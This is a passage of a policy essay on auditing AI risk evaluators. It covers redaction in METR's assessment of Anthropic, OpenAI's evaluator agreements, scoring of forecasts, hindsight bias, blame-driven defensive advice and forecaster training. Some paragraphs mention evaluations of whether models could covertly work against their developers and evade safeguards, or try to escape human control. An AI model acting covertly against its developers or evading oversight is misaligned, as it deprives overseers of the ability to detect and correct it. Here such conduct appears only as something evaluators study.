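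METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to rely on METR's judgment, in its own words, "much more than would be ideal".

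Earlier redactions had mattered much less. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what METR had left out of its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None of it affected the conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could still write that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The change by November is probably a side effect of better access. An evaluator that spends eleven weeks with a company's internal records, rather than seeing only benchmark scores, will base its conclusions on the material the company least wants to publish.

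### The case for redaction and the case against

Anthropic says it withholds some evidence because it could help people who want to do harm, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. For the November report, White cited only commercial sensitivity and the danger of accelerating other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

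The worry about acceleration deserves some weight. METR's report is about how AI speeds up AI development, so its best evidence may also show others how to speed it up, and publishing it could worsen the risk METR was measuring. But a company hiding something embarrassing would give the same reason, and an outsider could not tell the difference. Byrne thought the refusal strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

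Cotra, whose time-horizon forecast METR's results have since tested, raises a different objection, that talk of auditing and verifying is premature. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while having to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra adds that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reflects a similar concern.

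Cotra's argument applies less strongly to a track-record audit than to a company audit, because an auditor can score a forecast without agreeing with the forecaster's method. The forecast does need a number and a deadline, and few forecasts have both yet.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

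Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it will produce fewer public claims for an auditor to check.

Apollo's publication terms resemble METR's at Anthropic, with some differences that matter to an auditor:

| | METR's November report on Anthropic | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
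|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data and staff; Anthropic could decline individual requests | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| What the company can redact | Anything not already public | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | That they exist, and whether findings depend on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

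OpenAI's promise not to suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable is valuable, though Apollo would need a way to challenge a redaction whose motive it doubted. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An attestation would help a later auditor because it commits the company to a specific statement. If that statement turns out to be false, the auditor can attribute the error to the company's information rather than Apollo's judgment.

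On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise. OpenAI gives its assessors some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. That suits a focused study but makes it harder for an assessor to find a problem nobody anticipated.

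### What redaction does to a later audit

An auditor can calculate a Brier score from just a probability and an outcome, but needs to see the evidence behind the judgment to explain the score. Suppose an evaluator gives a 10% chance that a company's next model will be able to run a research project unaided, and the model can. The squared error is 0.81. The company may have supplied misleading data, in which case evaluators should check such data themselves. The evaluator may have misread good data, in which case it should change its methods. Or 10% may have been a sensible estimate, and the evaluator was unlucky. Without the evidence, an auditor can't tell which explanation is right. A long run of similar misses would show that something was wrong, but the auditor still couldn't identify the cause.

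Redaction can also change the claim itself. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

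Someone coding the public sentence might reasonably give it a 90% chance of being true, and someone coding the private one might give it 65%. If the real figure was above two, the squared error would be 0.81 for the public wording and 0.42 for the private one, so an auditor with only the public version would judge the company's forecasters to be much more overconfident than they were. The company could not fairly complain, because it chose the wording, but an evaluator could if someone else redacted its caveats.

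Auditors cannot judge some claims without the hidden evidence. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An auditor with the scores could repeat these calculations. But METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Nobody can rerun the year without AI, so an auditor could only judge whether 80% was a fair conclusion from the evidence METR saw, and most of the public cannot know what that evidence was.

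### Who ran the earlier reviews

People who have reviewed past expert advice have faced the same choice between access and independence. Those with the most access usually had a stake in the result or owed their position to someone who did.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What weakens their credibility |
|---|---|---|
| American validity studies, 1955–62 | The secret evidence, and the colleagues who had used it | The agencies judged their own estimates, with no common standard |
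| Mandel and Barnes on Canadian analysts | Probabilities that appeared only in internal drafts | Barnes had directed the analysts |
| Manley and colleagues on England's Covid projections | The projections of every modelling team | Each team had a representative among the reviewers |
| Stastny and Lehner on American intelligence reports | The finished reports, without the analysts' own probabilities | Readers had to infer what the analysts meant |
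| UK Covid-19 Inquiry | Anything the chair could order people to produce | The prime minister under scrutiny had the final say on its scope |

Stastny and Lehner, who had the least to gain from a flattering result, had the most trouble establishing what they had measured. In Canada, a fully independent outsider who arrived in 2012 with no help from inside might never have found the drafts that Barnes knew about.

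The Canadian study also shows how to limit the damage from a conflict of interest. Outside experts judged the outcomes, and the scores came from standard formulas. Barnes's position could still have affected which statements counted as forecasts. Manley and colleagues had even less room to favour themselves when scoring, because their outcomes were counts of patients and deaths. But they chose the comparisons, and they left out a simple baseline that might have beaten every team.

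The auditor's independence matters most where the audit requires judgment. An evaluator's own staff can safely calculate the scores, because anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. They should not choose the sample, decide whether a vague prediction came true, or pick the baseline. They should help explain the errors, since they know what they were thinking at the time, but someone else should write the explanation.

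### Keeping the auditor independent of the evaluator

If an evaluator pays its own auditor, it can look for a lenient one. Governments and foundations could instead pay into a common fund and, before anyone sees a score, set the auditor's budget for several years. Existing funding ties can also create conflicts of interest. For example, AISI is both a donor to METR and its partner, so if AISI audited METR, it would be judging an organisation it helps fund.

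Government institutes have a similar problem with who appoints the auditor. AISI is part of a ministry, and ministers have reason to want a good result if they relied on its advice, or a bad one if they ignored it. A parliamentary committee or an independent statistics regulator could appoint the auditor instead. One such regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, has already made an official inquiry correct an overconfident claim about 23,000 Covid deaths.

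Finding staff is the hardest part, because the people who understand AI evaluations best have often worked with the people who write them. If everyone with a connection were barred, the auditor could not tell a fair test from a rigged one. A more practical approach is to have statisticians and forecasting researchers from other fields do the scoring, and to use AI specialists only to judge outcomes. Those specialists should declare their ties and stay out of cases involving a recent employer. They should also agree not to join the evaluator for a year or two afterwards, since someone who hopes for a job there may go easy on it.

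The auditor should choose what to examine by drawing a random sample from the evaluator's prediction log and adding the claims that mattered most to decisions. The evaluator should see the draft and be able to correct factual errors. It should not be able to edit the verdicts, the way Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, or delay them until people lose interest. If the evaluator disputes a verdict, the auditor can print the objection next to it.

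An auditor needs permission from both the evaluator and the company to see confidential material, and the evaluator's own rules may be the first obstacle. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Even a METR colleague checking an old judgment might therefore be unable to see what it was based on. An auditor will have to negotiate access before an evaluation starts, when the company still wants the evaluator's help and nobody knows whether the findings will be awkward.

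### Ways to open the evidence without publishing it

The agreement could require the evaluator to deposit the unredacted report and a copy of the evidence behind each main judgment with a trusted third party on the day of the judgment. The deposit would stay sealed until an audit needed it. This would at least preserve the evidence, whereas a hash can only prove that a surviving file has not changed. METR's team works at Anthropic on Anthropic's equipment, so some of the evidence it relied on may never leave the company without such a requirement.

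Commercial secrets can be released after a delay because they lose their value. Open-weight models reach the cyber ability of closed ones within months, so much of what Anthropic knew about training in October 2026 will probably be little use to a rival in 2029. Each redaction could carry a reason and an expiry date. Information that would help someone build a weapon should have no expiry date, but a company would have to claim that specific reason, and an auditor could check whether the claim was honest. Delayed release has a precedent in intelligence work. Friedman and Zeckhauser could study old National Intelligence Estimates only because the government had declassified them. Some were nearly 50 years old by then, and an AI evaluator cannot wait that long to learn from a mistake.

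For anything more urgent, a few auditors with security clearance could read the evidence in confidence. Byrne's request relies on the same idea, that information withheld from the public for good reason can still be shown to some people. Anthropic already accepts this to some extent, since it showed METR the evidence. Cleared auditors could publish the scores and sort the errors by cause without revealing details. They could report, for example, that an evaluator made nine serious misses in two years, four of them because a company's data were wrong. METR has started on the labelling such work would need. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and METR tried to mark every conclusion that non-public evidence had informed.

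Relying on cleared auditors requires the public to trust one more group whose work it cannot check. That would be easier to accept if two auditors from different institutions worked on the same files separately and published how often they disagreed. It would also help if outsiders could repeat the old audits as deposits reached their release dates, to see whether the auditors had been fair.

All of this depends on companies agreeing to it, and a company that dislikes the terms can choose another evaluator. Governments could address this when they license or officially recognise evaluators. The usual conditions, such as qualified staff, sound procedures and no shares in the companies they test, would not show whether an evaluator's past judgments were right. To find that out, a government would have to require, as a condition of licensing or recognition, that evaluators keep a prediction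 log, open it to an outside auditor and publish the results, and that companies let the auditor see whatever the evaluator saw.

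## How the prospect of blame changes advice

Evaluators who know that an auditor will read their prediction log may try harder to be right, but they may also try to avoid criticism, which is often easier. Suppose an evaluator rates a model as low-risk and someone then uses it to cause a disaster. In hindsight the danger seems obvious, and people blame the evaluator for missing it. Other evaluators notice and rate the next model more harshly, even though they have no new evidence about it.

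Psychologists have tested the early steps of this process in experiments. Showing that blame changes what real advisers write is harder, because advisers have many other reasons to be cautious.

### Why failures look obvious afterwards

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the founding experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. Students in Israel read short accounts of real events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence giving the war's outcome, which was different for each group and false for three of them.

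| Outcome | Estimate without an ending | Estimate by the group given this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The estimates in the last column add up to about 170%, so the groups can't all have been right about what the account implied. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and knowing the ending raised the estimate every time, by an average of 11 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave much more weight to British officers' having learned caution from early defeats than did students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Investigators who read old files after a disaster could make the same mistake.

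Fischhoff accepted that people can legitimately learn from an outcome, so in a second experiment he asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still overestimated what they would have known, and in a third experiment students overestimated what other people had known.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. But there is other evidence for hindsight bias. Tetlock found that political experts remembered their own forecasts as closer to what happened than they had been.

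Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, looked for a different error, in which people know exactly how risky a decision was and still think worse of it because it turned out badly. They gave 20 American students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions.

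In the original experiment, each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably hid some of the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version. People rated decisions that succeeded 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than decisions that failed, a bigger gap than in the original. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said that the outcome should not count. Reminding a minister or a journalist to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

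Baron and Hershey point out that judging people by results can be reasonable when others don't know what they knew at the time, especially if they have a motive to hide it. A bad outcome is then some evidence of a bad decision. The public is in this position when a company redacts the evidence behind an evaluator's judgment. An evaluator that wants people to judge it on what it knew must be able to show that information to the public, or at least to an auditor.

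### How fear of one error changes a forecast

People seldom blame advisers equally for misses and false alarms. A missed disaster has victims, a date, and often a document in which somebody played down the danger. The burden of a false alarm usually falls on many people, and the adviser can say that precautions prevented the harm. But a false alarm can also become a scandal, as the one about Iraq's weapons did.

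Politicians have little reason to say how they would balance missed attacks against false alarms. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) notes that few would admit to tolerating any failure to predict a radiological bomb attack on an American city. Taken literally, zero tolerance would mean accepting any number of false alarms.

Critics who blame one kind of error more than the other distort forecasts, just as a scoring rule that penalizes the two unequally does. Suppose an adviser believes that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, and that blame grows with the square of the forecast's error, as in a Brier score. If critics blame a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, the adviser minimizes expected blame by saying 50%. After a scandal over a false alarm, critics might instead blame false alarms four times as heavily, and the adviser would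 then minimize expected blame by saying about 6%, while still believing 20%.

A reader who knew how the adviser weighed the two errors could work back from the stated 50% to the adviser's actual estimate of 20%, but advisers do not publish those weights and may not know them. An auditor could still find signs of the distortion. If the adviser distorts every forecast this way, events given a 50% probability will happen about 20% of the time, so calibration will be poor. Discrimination will be unaffected, because more likely events will still get higher probabilities. A mistaken assumption can produce the same pattern, so the auditor would also need to check whether the errors changed direction after a scandal.

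### Swinging from one error to the other

Tetlock and Mellers argue that American intelligence agencies often swing between warning too readily and warning too reluctantly, a pattern they call "accountability ping-pong". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused the agencies of failing to piece together the evidence of a threat. After the invasion of Iraq, critics accused them of reading too much into the evidence. An agency criticised for missing a threat starts to warn on weaker evidence. The resulting false alarms damage its credibility, so it demands stronger evidence before it warns, until it misses another threat.

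The agency gets no better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. To see why, suppose analysts score foreign governments for signs of collapse and warn about every government above a certain score. The scores follow a bell curve, and governments that will collapse score one standard deviation higher on average than those that will survive.

| Analysts' approach | Collapses they warn about | Surviving governments they wrongly warn about |
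|---|---|---|
| Low threshold for warning | 84% | 50% |
| High threshold for warning | 50% | 16% |
| High threshold, with better evidence that puts the averages two standard deviations apart | 84% | 16% |

Changing the threshold only trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse. Better evidence or analysis can reduce misses without adding false alarms, but an agency busy responding to the last scandal may not invest in either. These figures are invented, and Tetlock and Mellers concede that nobody knows the real ones for American intelligence.

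Some historical evidence supports the theory. Butler's committee thought that British agencies had over-reacted to their earlier underestimate of Iraq's nuclear programme. The American Estimate on Iraq also fits, since it came 13 months after the September 2001 attacks. But the old assumptions and bad sources behind it could have misled analysts even without the attacks. Counting the agencies' warnings before and after each scandal would be a better test.

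Vague wording protects advisers from blame both for missing an event and for predicting one that doesn't happen. Tetlock and Mellers think that an agency facing unpredictable blame would rationally make its estimates as open-ended and hard to disprove as it could get away with. In their hypothetical forecast, China "might eventually" break up into regional fiefdoms, but only if its leaders mismanage several problems and global growth stalls for a long time. An agency that made this forecast could claim success if China broke up, and nobody could call it wrong if China didn't.

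### Cautious analysts and pessimistic models

The Canadian intelligence analysts behaved partly as the theory predicts. Mandel and Barnes found that they were typically underconfident by 7.1 percentage points on the forecasts that mattered more to policymakers and by 4.4 points on the rest. Importance still made a difference after controlling for the difficulty of the forecasts. But the analysts made few forecasts close to 50%, whereas analysts who cared only about protecting themselves would have made many.

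In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts who had little blame to fear. Before a training course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of cities. Kelly and Mandel expected them to be overconfident without the usual pressure. The analysts were overconfident when they had to give ranges that would contain the true figure 90% of the time, but they were still underconfident about whether statements were true or false. Fear of blame therefore can't be the only reason for underconfidence, although a quiz about cities is very different from an analyst's normal work.

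British Covid-19 models tended to predict too many hospital admissions. According to Keeling and colleagues, the Warwick team made errors in 2021 partly because it overestimated how much people would mix and relied on early estimates of vaccine effectiveness that were too low. Better treatment may explain why the first projections that year overestimated deaths. The team also deliberately included cautious scenarios, because the government wanted to know whether reopening could overwhelm hospitals. Fear of blame is another possible explanation, since modellers had badly underestimated the epidemic's growth in March 2020, but it is not among the reasons Keeling and colleagues give.

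Some of the team's assumptions lowered its projections. In February 2021, for example, it assumed that vaccination would go faster than it did. Modellers who mainly feared another underestimate would have assumed a slower rollout, although the team based its assumption on information from the Cabinet Office, a government department. The Covid evidence does not show that blame had much effect.

Sherman Kent's relief when the validity studies ended does not show that the prospect of blame changes advice. The studies were secret and mostly favourable, so his office had little public criticism to fear from them. Kent also remembered the postmortems on the same estimates as "a major pain in the neck", which suggests he may just have been glad to have less work.

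### The L'Aquila trial

*New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial* (Marzocchi, 2013) recounts how advisers in Italy came to face prison. Tremors began near the city of L'Aquila at the start of 2009. The strongest of these, of magnitude 4.2, came on 30 March, and a government commission on major risks met the next day. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. In October 2012, a court sentenced seven experts who had attended the meeting to six years in prison for manslaughter.

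The 2016 paper *Looking Backward and Forward* uses the verdict as an example of hindsight bias, arguing that the court expected the experts to have known more than they could. The risk does seem to have been low. PNSN, which monitors earthquakes in the American Pacific Northwest, estimated that a person in L'Aquila's weakest type of building had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an earthquake that night. By that estimate, the danger was far too small to justify an evacuation.

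But the prosecutors had charged the experts with failing to assess the risk adequately and falsely reassuring the public, not with failing to predict an earthquake. Eos reports that the charges covered 29 of the deaths. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* uses the trial documents to make the same point against the many commentators who had called the case a trial of science. People can be wrong to reassure the public even when a disaster is unlikely.

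In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. It upheld part of the conviction of Bernardo De Bernardinis, a former deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department who had publicly played down the danger, and reduced his sentence to two years. According to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*, the judges could link an expert's words to what victims did only in his case. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) reports that his conviction covered only 13 of the 29 deaths. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the scientists' analysis had been technically correct, but that seismologists should not take the result as a vindication of their procedures. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila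 earthquake case* (2015).

The first L'Aquila verdict may have changed the advice Italians received. Three months later, on 31 January 2013, the Civil Protection Department warned mayors in Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany, that strong tremors were possible. Mayors told people to leave their homes, and staff emptied hospitals and care homes, according to the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*. No earthquake came. Franco Gabrielli, the department's head, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". A spokesperson said that if the risk was between zero and 40%, scientists would now say 40%.

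Someone who feared a miss would behave that way, but these witnesses had a stake in the argument because De Bernardinis had been deputy head of their department. Garfagnana had also had a very similar alarm in January 1985, long before the trial, when residents left their homes after a warning on the television news (Blitz Quotidiano, 2013). No earthquake came then either, and people accused the civil protection service of raising a false alarm. In 2013 the authorities emphasised that the mayors had decided on the evacuation (barganews, 2013). By passing on a warning and leaving the decision to the mayors, the department could answer critics whether or not an earthquake came.

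### Judging advisers by their results or their methods

Bad luck can make good advisers look incompetent, so it may seem fairer to judge them by how they reached their advice (process accountability) than by whether they turned out right (outcome accountability). The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that intelligence analysts often already answer more for following procedures than for accuracy. Most early laboratory research favoured process accountability, finding that people who had to answer for results thought less carefully and were more likely to persist with failing decisions.

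Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that those experiments mostly lasted a single session and used tasks in which luck played little part. In their own test, which was part of a forecasting tournament, 1,850 people spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers gave everyone in the main experiment the same training, then randomly assigned each person to be judged on accuracy, on process or equally on both.

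Half of the process score measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful each person's written reasoning was. Chang and colleagues then averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible).

| What forecasters had to answer for | Brier score |
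|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did best, and their lead over those held accountable for their process grew with time. People held accountable for nothing scored 0.411, but they are a less reliable benchmark because Chang and colleagues had not assigned them randomly. Written reasoning from the process group and from the group held accountable for both helped other people improve their forecasts more than reasoning from the accuracy-only group did. An AI evaluator needs to be accurate and to explain its reasoning to people who must act on it, which is a reason to hold it accountable for both accuracy and process.

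Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a better process score might have closed the gap. Their result also does not show that public blame makes people more accurate. The accuracy group answered up to 137 questions and received a new score about three times a month. Nobody risked losing a job, and one very wrong answer hardly changed the average. AI evaluators can reproduce those conditions for predictions about test scores, but not for predictions about catastrophes, where there may be nothing to judge for years except the process.

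### What defensive advice from AI evaluators would look like

The public may blame AI evaluators for a disaster if they miss a danger. If they raise a false alarm, they may delay a profitable product and annoy the company whose permission they need to test the next one. An evaluator who fears both outcomes can write a vague report.

The phrase "we cannot rule it out" protects evaluators from blame if a harm occurs, and it isn't wrong if the harm doesn't occur. Readers cannot tell whether it means a 1% chance or a 60% chance. The phrase can also be honest, since a few failed attempts at a task don't rule out that a model can do it. METR used similar words about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but alongside a risk judgment that readers could check. Giving only the caveat would have been defensive. An auditor can ask evaluators who use the phrase to record a probability in their log.

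Evaluators can also protect themselves by publishing wider ranges. Suppose an evaluator believes, with 80% confidence, that the best model's time horizon will be between 20 and 80 hours next year. If critics notice only misses, it is safer to publish a range of 5 to 300 hours. The interval score removes most of that temptation because it adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. If the true figure is 90 hours, the honest range misses but scores 60 + 10 × 10 = 160, while the defensive range scores 295.

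Evaluators who are afraid of being wrong may stop giving dates, or describe past trends and leave readers to extend them, because they cannot be marked down for predictions they never made. A disclaimer is not enough to show this fear, since AISI's could be explained by its limited data. But an auditor can count how many claims with a date and a probability an evaluator publishes each year. A sharp fall after an embarrassing miss would suggest that the evaluator is avoiding blame.

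AISI may soon show whether blame discourages evaluators from making forecasts. If journalists and MPs treat its admission of surprise about Zero Energy as a confession of incompetence, it will have little reason to say how long it expects its next test to last. If it publishes a date and a probability for that test, the reaction will not have deterred it.

### Rules that protect advisers

An auditor could reduce the pressure of blame by publishing scores for teams instead of named people, not penalizing a single miss, and publishing successes as prominently as failures. Each of these rules carries some risk of letting evaluators escape responsibility.

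Team scores make it harder for the press to blame an individual, but they could also hide a weak forecaster behind strong colleagues. Some of the evidence that scoring helps comes from Chang and colleagues, who gave personal scores and rankings to forecasters working alone. An evaluator could score each staff member privately and let the auditor publish only the team's score. The head of the organisation should still answer publicly for its overall record.

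A rule against punishing single misses makes sense because even well-calibrated evaluators are sometimes wrong. A perfectly calibrated person who makes 20 independent claims at 90% confidence has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong. A government that dismissed people for their first miss would eventually lose nearly everyone who was willing to state a probability. The rule should cover jobs, budgets and contracts, but it should not prevent an investigation. A miss at 99% confidence is a good reason to examine how the evaluator reached that claim.

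Evaluators who invent results, hide evidence or reassure the public in terms that their own analysis does not support should lose the rule's protection, regardless of the outcome. The Italian appeal court's distinction between the scientists' analysis and De Bernardinis's public reassurance is a useful precedent. Protection should also depend on keeping a complete log that includes the evaluator's reasons, because without one the public has little except the outcome to judge whether a miss was reasonable. This requirement answers much of the objection, because evaluators would have to give up secrecy in return for protection.

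Correct predictions rarely get the attention that disasters do, so publishing successes corrects an imbalance. But an evaluator could use this practice to advertise a long list of easy successes. The auditor should therefore publish every prediction in the sample, along with how well a simple baseline did on the same questions.

These rules will be hard to introduce after a disaster, when people want someone to blame. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that intelligence agencies talk privately to politicians from both parties about why the blame game is so hard to stop, and then agree with them on how to measure accuracy. An AI safety institute could try the same with ministers and opposition MPs before its first serious public failure. Some politicians might still abandon the agreement after a failure. Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge that politicians may find it useful to draw on intelligence analysis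 when they are in power and to attack it when they are not.

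## Whether audits make later advice better

Abbot Smith thought that a review of old intelligence estimates should be "a vehicle of improvement, not merely of congratulation and abuse". A review could improve later advice if people who see their scores judge better, if their organisations change their methods, or if governments carry out the reforms that reviewers recommend. There is fairly good evidence that individuals can improve, at least on questions that resolve quickly, but the evidence on organisations is weak. Governments report what they have done about recommendations, but seldom whether the advice they receive has improved.

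### Training and feedback for individuals

Much of the best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of academics that entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi losing office in Italy before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence.

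The table shows Brier scores from the second year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period when a question was open. The scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| Group | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.39 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.36 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.32 |
| In teams, trained | 0.28 |
| Teams made up of the previous year's top 2% | 0.19 |

Teamwork helped about twice as much as training. The top forecasters did best by far, but the researchers had picked them for their earlier accuracy, so their score does not show how much working together helped them.

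The benefit of training was modest but reliable. In four annual tournaments, trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones, and were still ahead at the end of each season, about nine months after the course. Moore et al. (2017) analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts from the first three years and found that an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. But there was little overconfidence to remove. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and were right 63.3% of the time. If half of the forecasts came from trained people, training cut the gap from about 2.8 percentage points to 1.4.

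These experiments tested training, not audits. Everyone in the tournament could see their own scores, including the people without training, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of being scored. More relevantly, people who returned after a full season of scores were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Those who updated their forecasts more often did better, but that may be because keen people forecast better anyway.

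Laboratory experiments have tested feedback more directly. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, asked people for 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Showing them how well their probabilities had matched events made their later forecasts better calibrated. In a similar experiment, reported in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, participants looked at a series of past values and gave a range for the next ones. They were overconfident at first, but their ranges improved significantly after feedback. This task is similar to extending a trend, as AI evaluators do.

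People may learn something simple from such feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions, and nearly all the improvement came after the first session. This suggests that people learned to move all their probabilities up or down a little, which one round of feedback could teach them.

A simple shift can also do harm, as Kelly and Mandel found when they retested their 70 Canadian analysts after a commercial training course. The online course took three to four hours and included six practice tests with feedback. It taught the analysts to compare a bet that paid $1,000 if their answer was right with a spin of a wheel that paid $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Analysts who preferred the wheel were too confident and should lower their figure, and those who preferred to bet on their answer should raise it. The course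 also told them to assume their answer was wrong and think of reasons why.

After the course, the analysts' ranges, which had been too narrow, improved by about one standard deviation, but their underconfidence about true-or-false statements grew by about a third of a standard deviation. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other, so Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly lowered confidence. Average overconfidence across both tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but this average hides the remaining errors, because overconfidence about ranges cancelled out underconfidence about statements.

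An evaluator should therefore find out whether its staff are overconfident or underconfident before it buys them a course. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident in their real work, and this course might have made them worse. Kelly and Mandel also had no untrained comparison group. They retested most analysts within a day or two, so their study cannot show how long the effects last.

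In field studies in the 1980s, Allan Murphy and colleagues found that feedback improved weather forecasters' calibration. But people who forecast rain learn the next day whether they were right, and they get this feedback hundreds of times a year. AI evaluators could get similar practice from predicting test results, but not from predicting serious harm.

### Correcting forecasts without teaching anyone

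Past scores can improve later forecasts even if the forecasters learn nothing. Suppose an evaluator's log shows that claims it made with 90% confidence came true only 75% of the time. A ministry can read the next 90% as 75%. Statisticians usually correct the whole scale at once with a formula such as

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the stated probability, p′ is the corrected one, and a is a number estimated from past results. If a is 1, nothing changes. If it is below 1, the formula moves every probability towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. If it is above 1, it moves them away from 50%. With a = 0.5, 90% becomes 75%. For events that do happen 75% of the time, that improves the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 1.

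The Good Judgment Project used a related method on its pooled forecasts. As Moore et al. explain, it gave less weight to old forecasts and pushed the combined probability away from 50%. The push accounts for the fact that forecasters often know different things. If five people with different evidence each arrive at 70%, someone who had all their evidence would probably be more confident. With a = 2, the formula turns 70% into 84%. The push would be a mistake if all five had read the same report.

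A ministry can easily make the correction using only the evaluator's log. But the correction leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it cannot help an evaluator that gives dangerous and harmless systems the same probability. It also works only while the evaluator's errors stay the same. If the evaluator has seen its scores and now says 75% where it used to say 90%, a ministry that still applies the old formula will read 75% as 63%. The evaluator and its readers therefore have to agree on who makes the correction, and someone has to recalculate it regularly.

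### American intelligence after 2004

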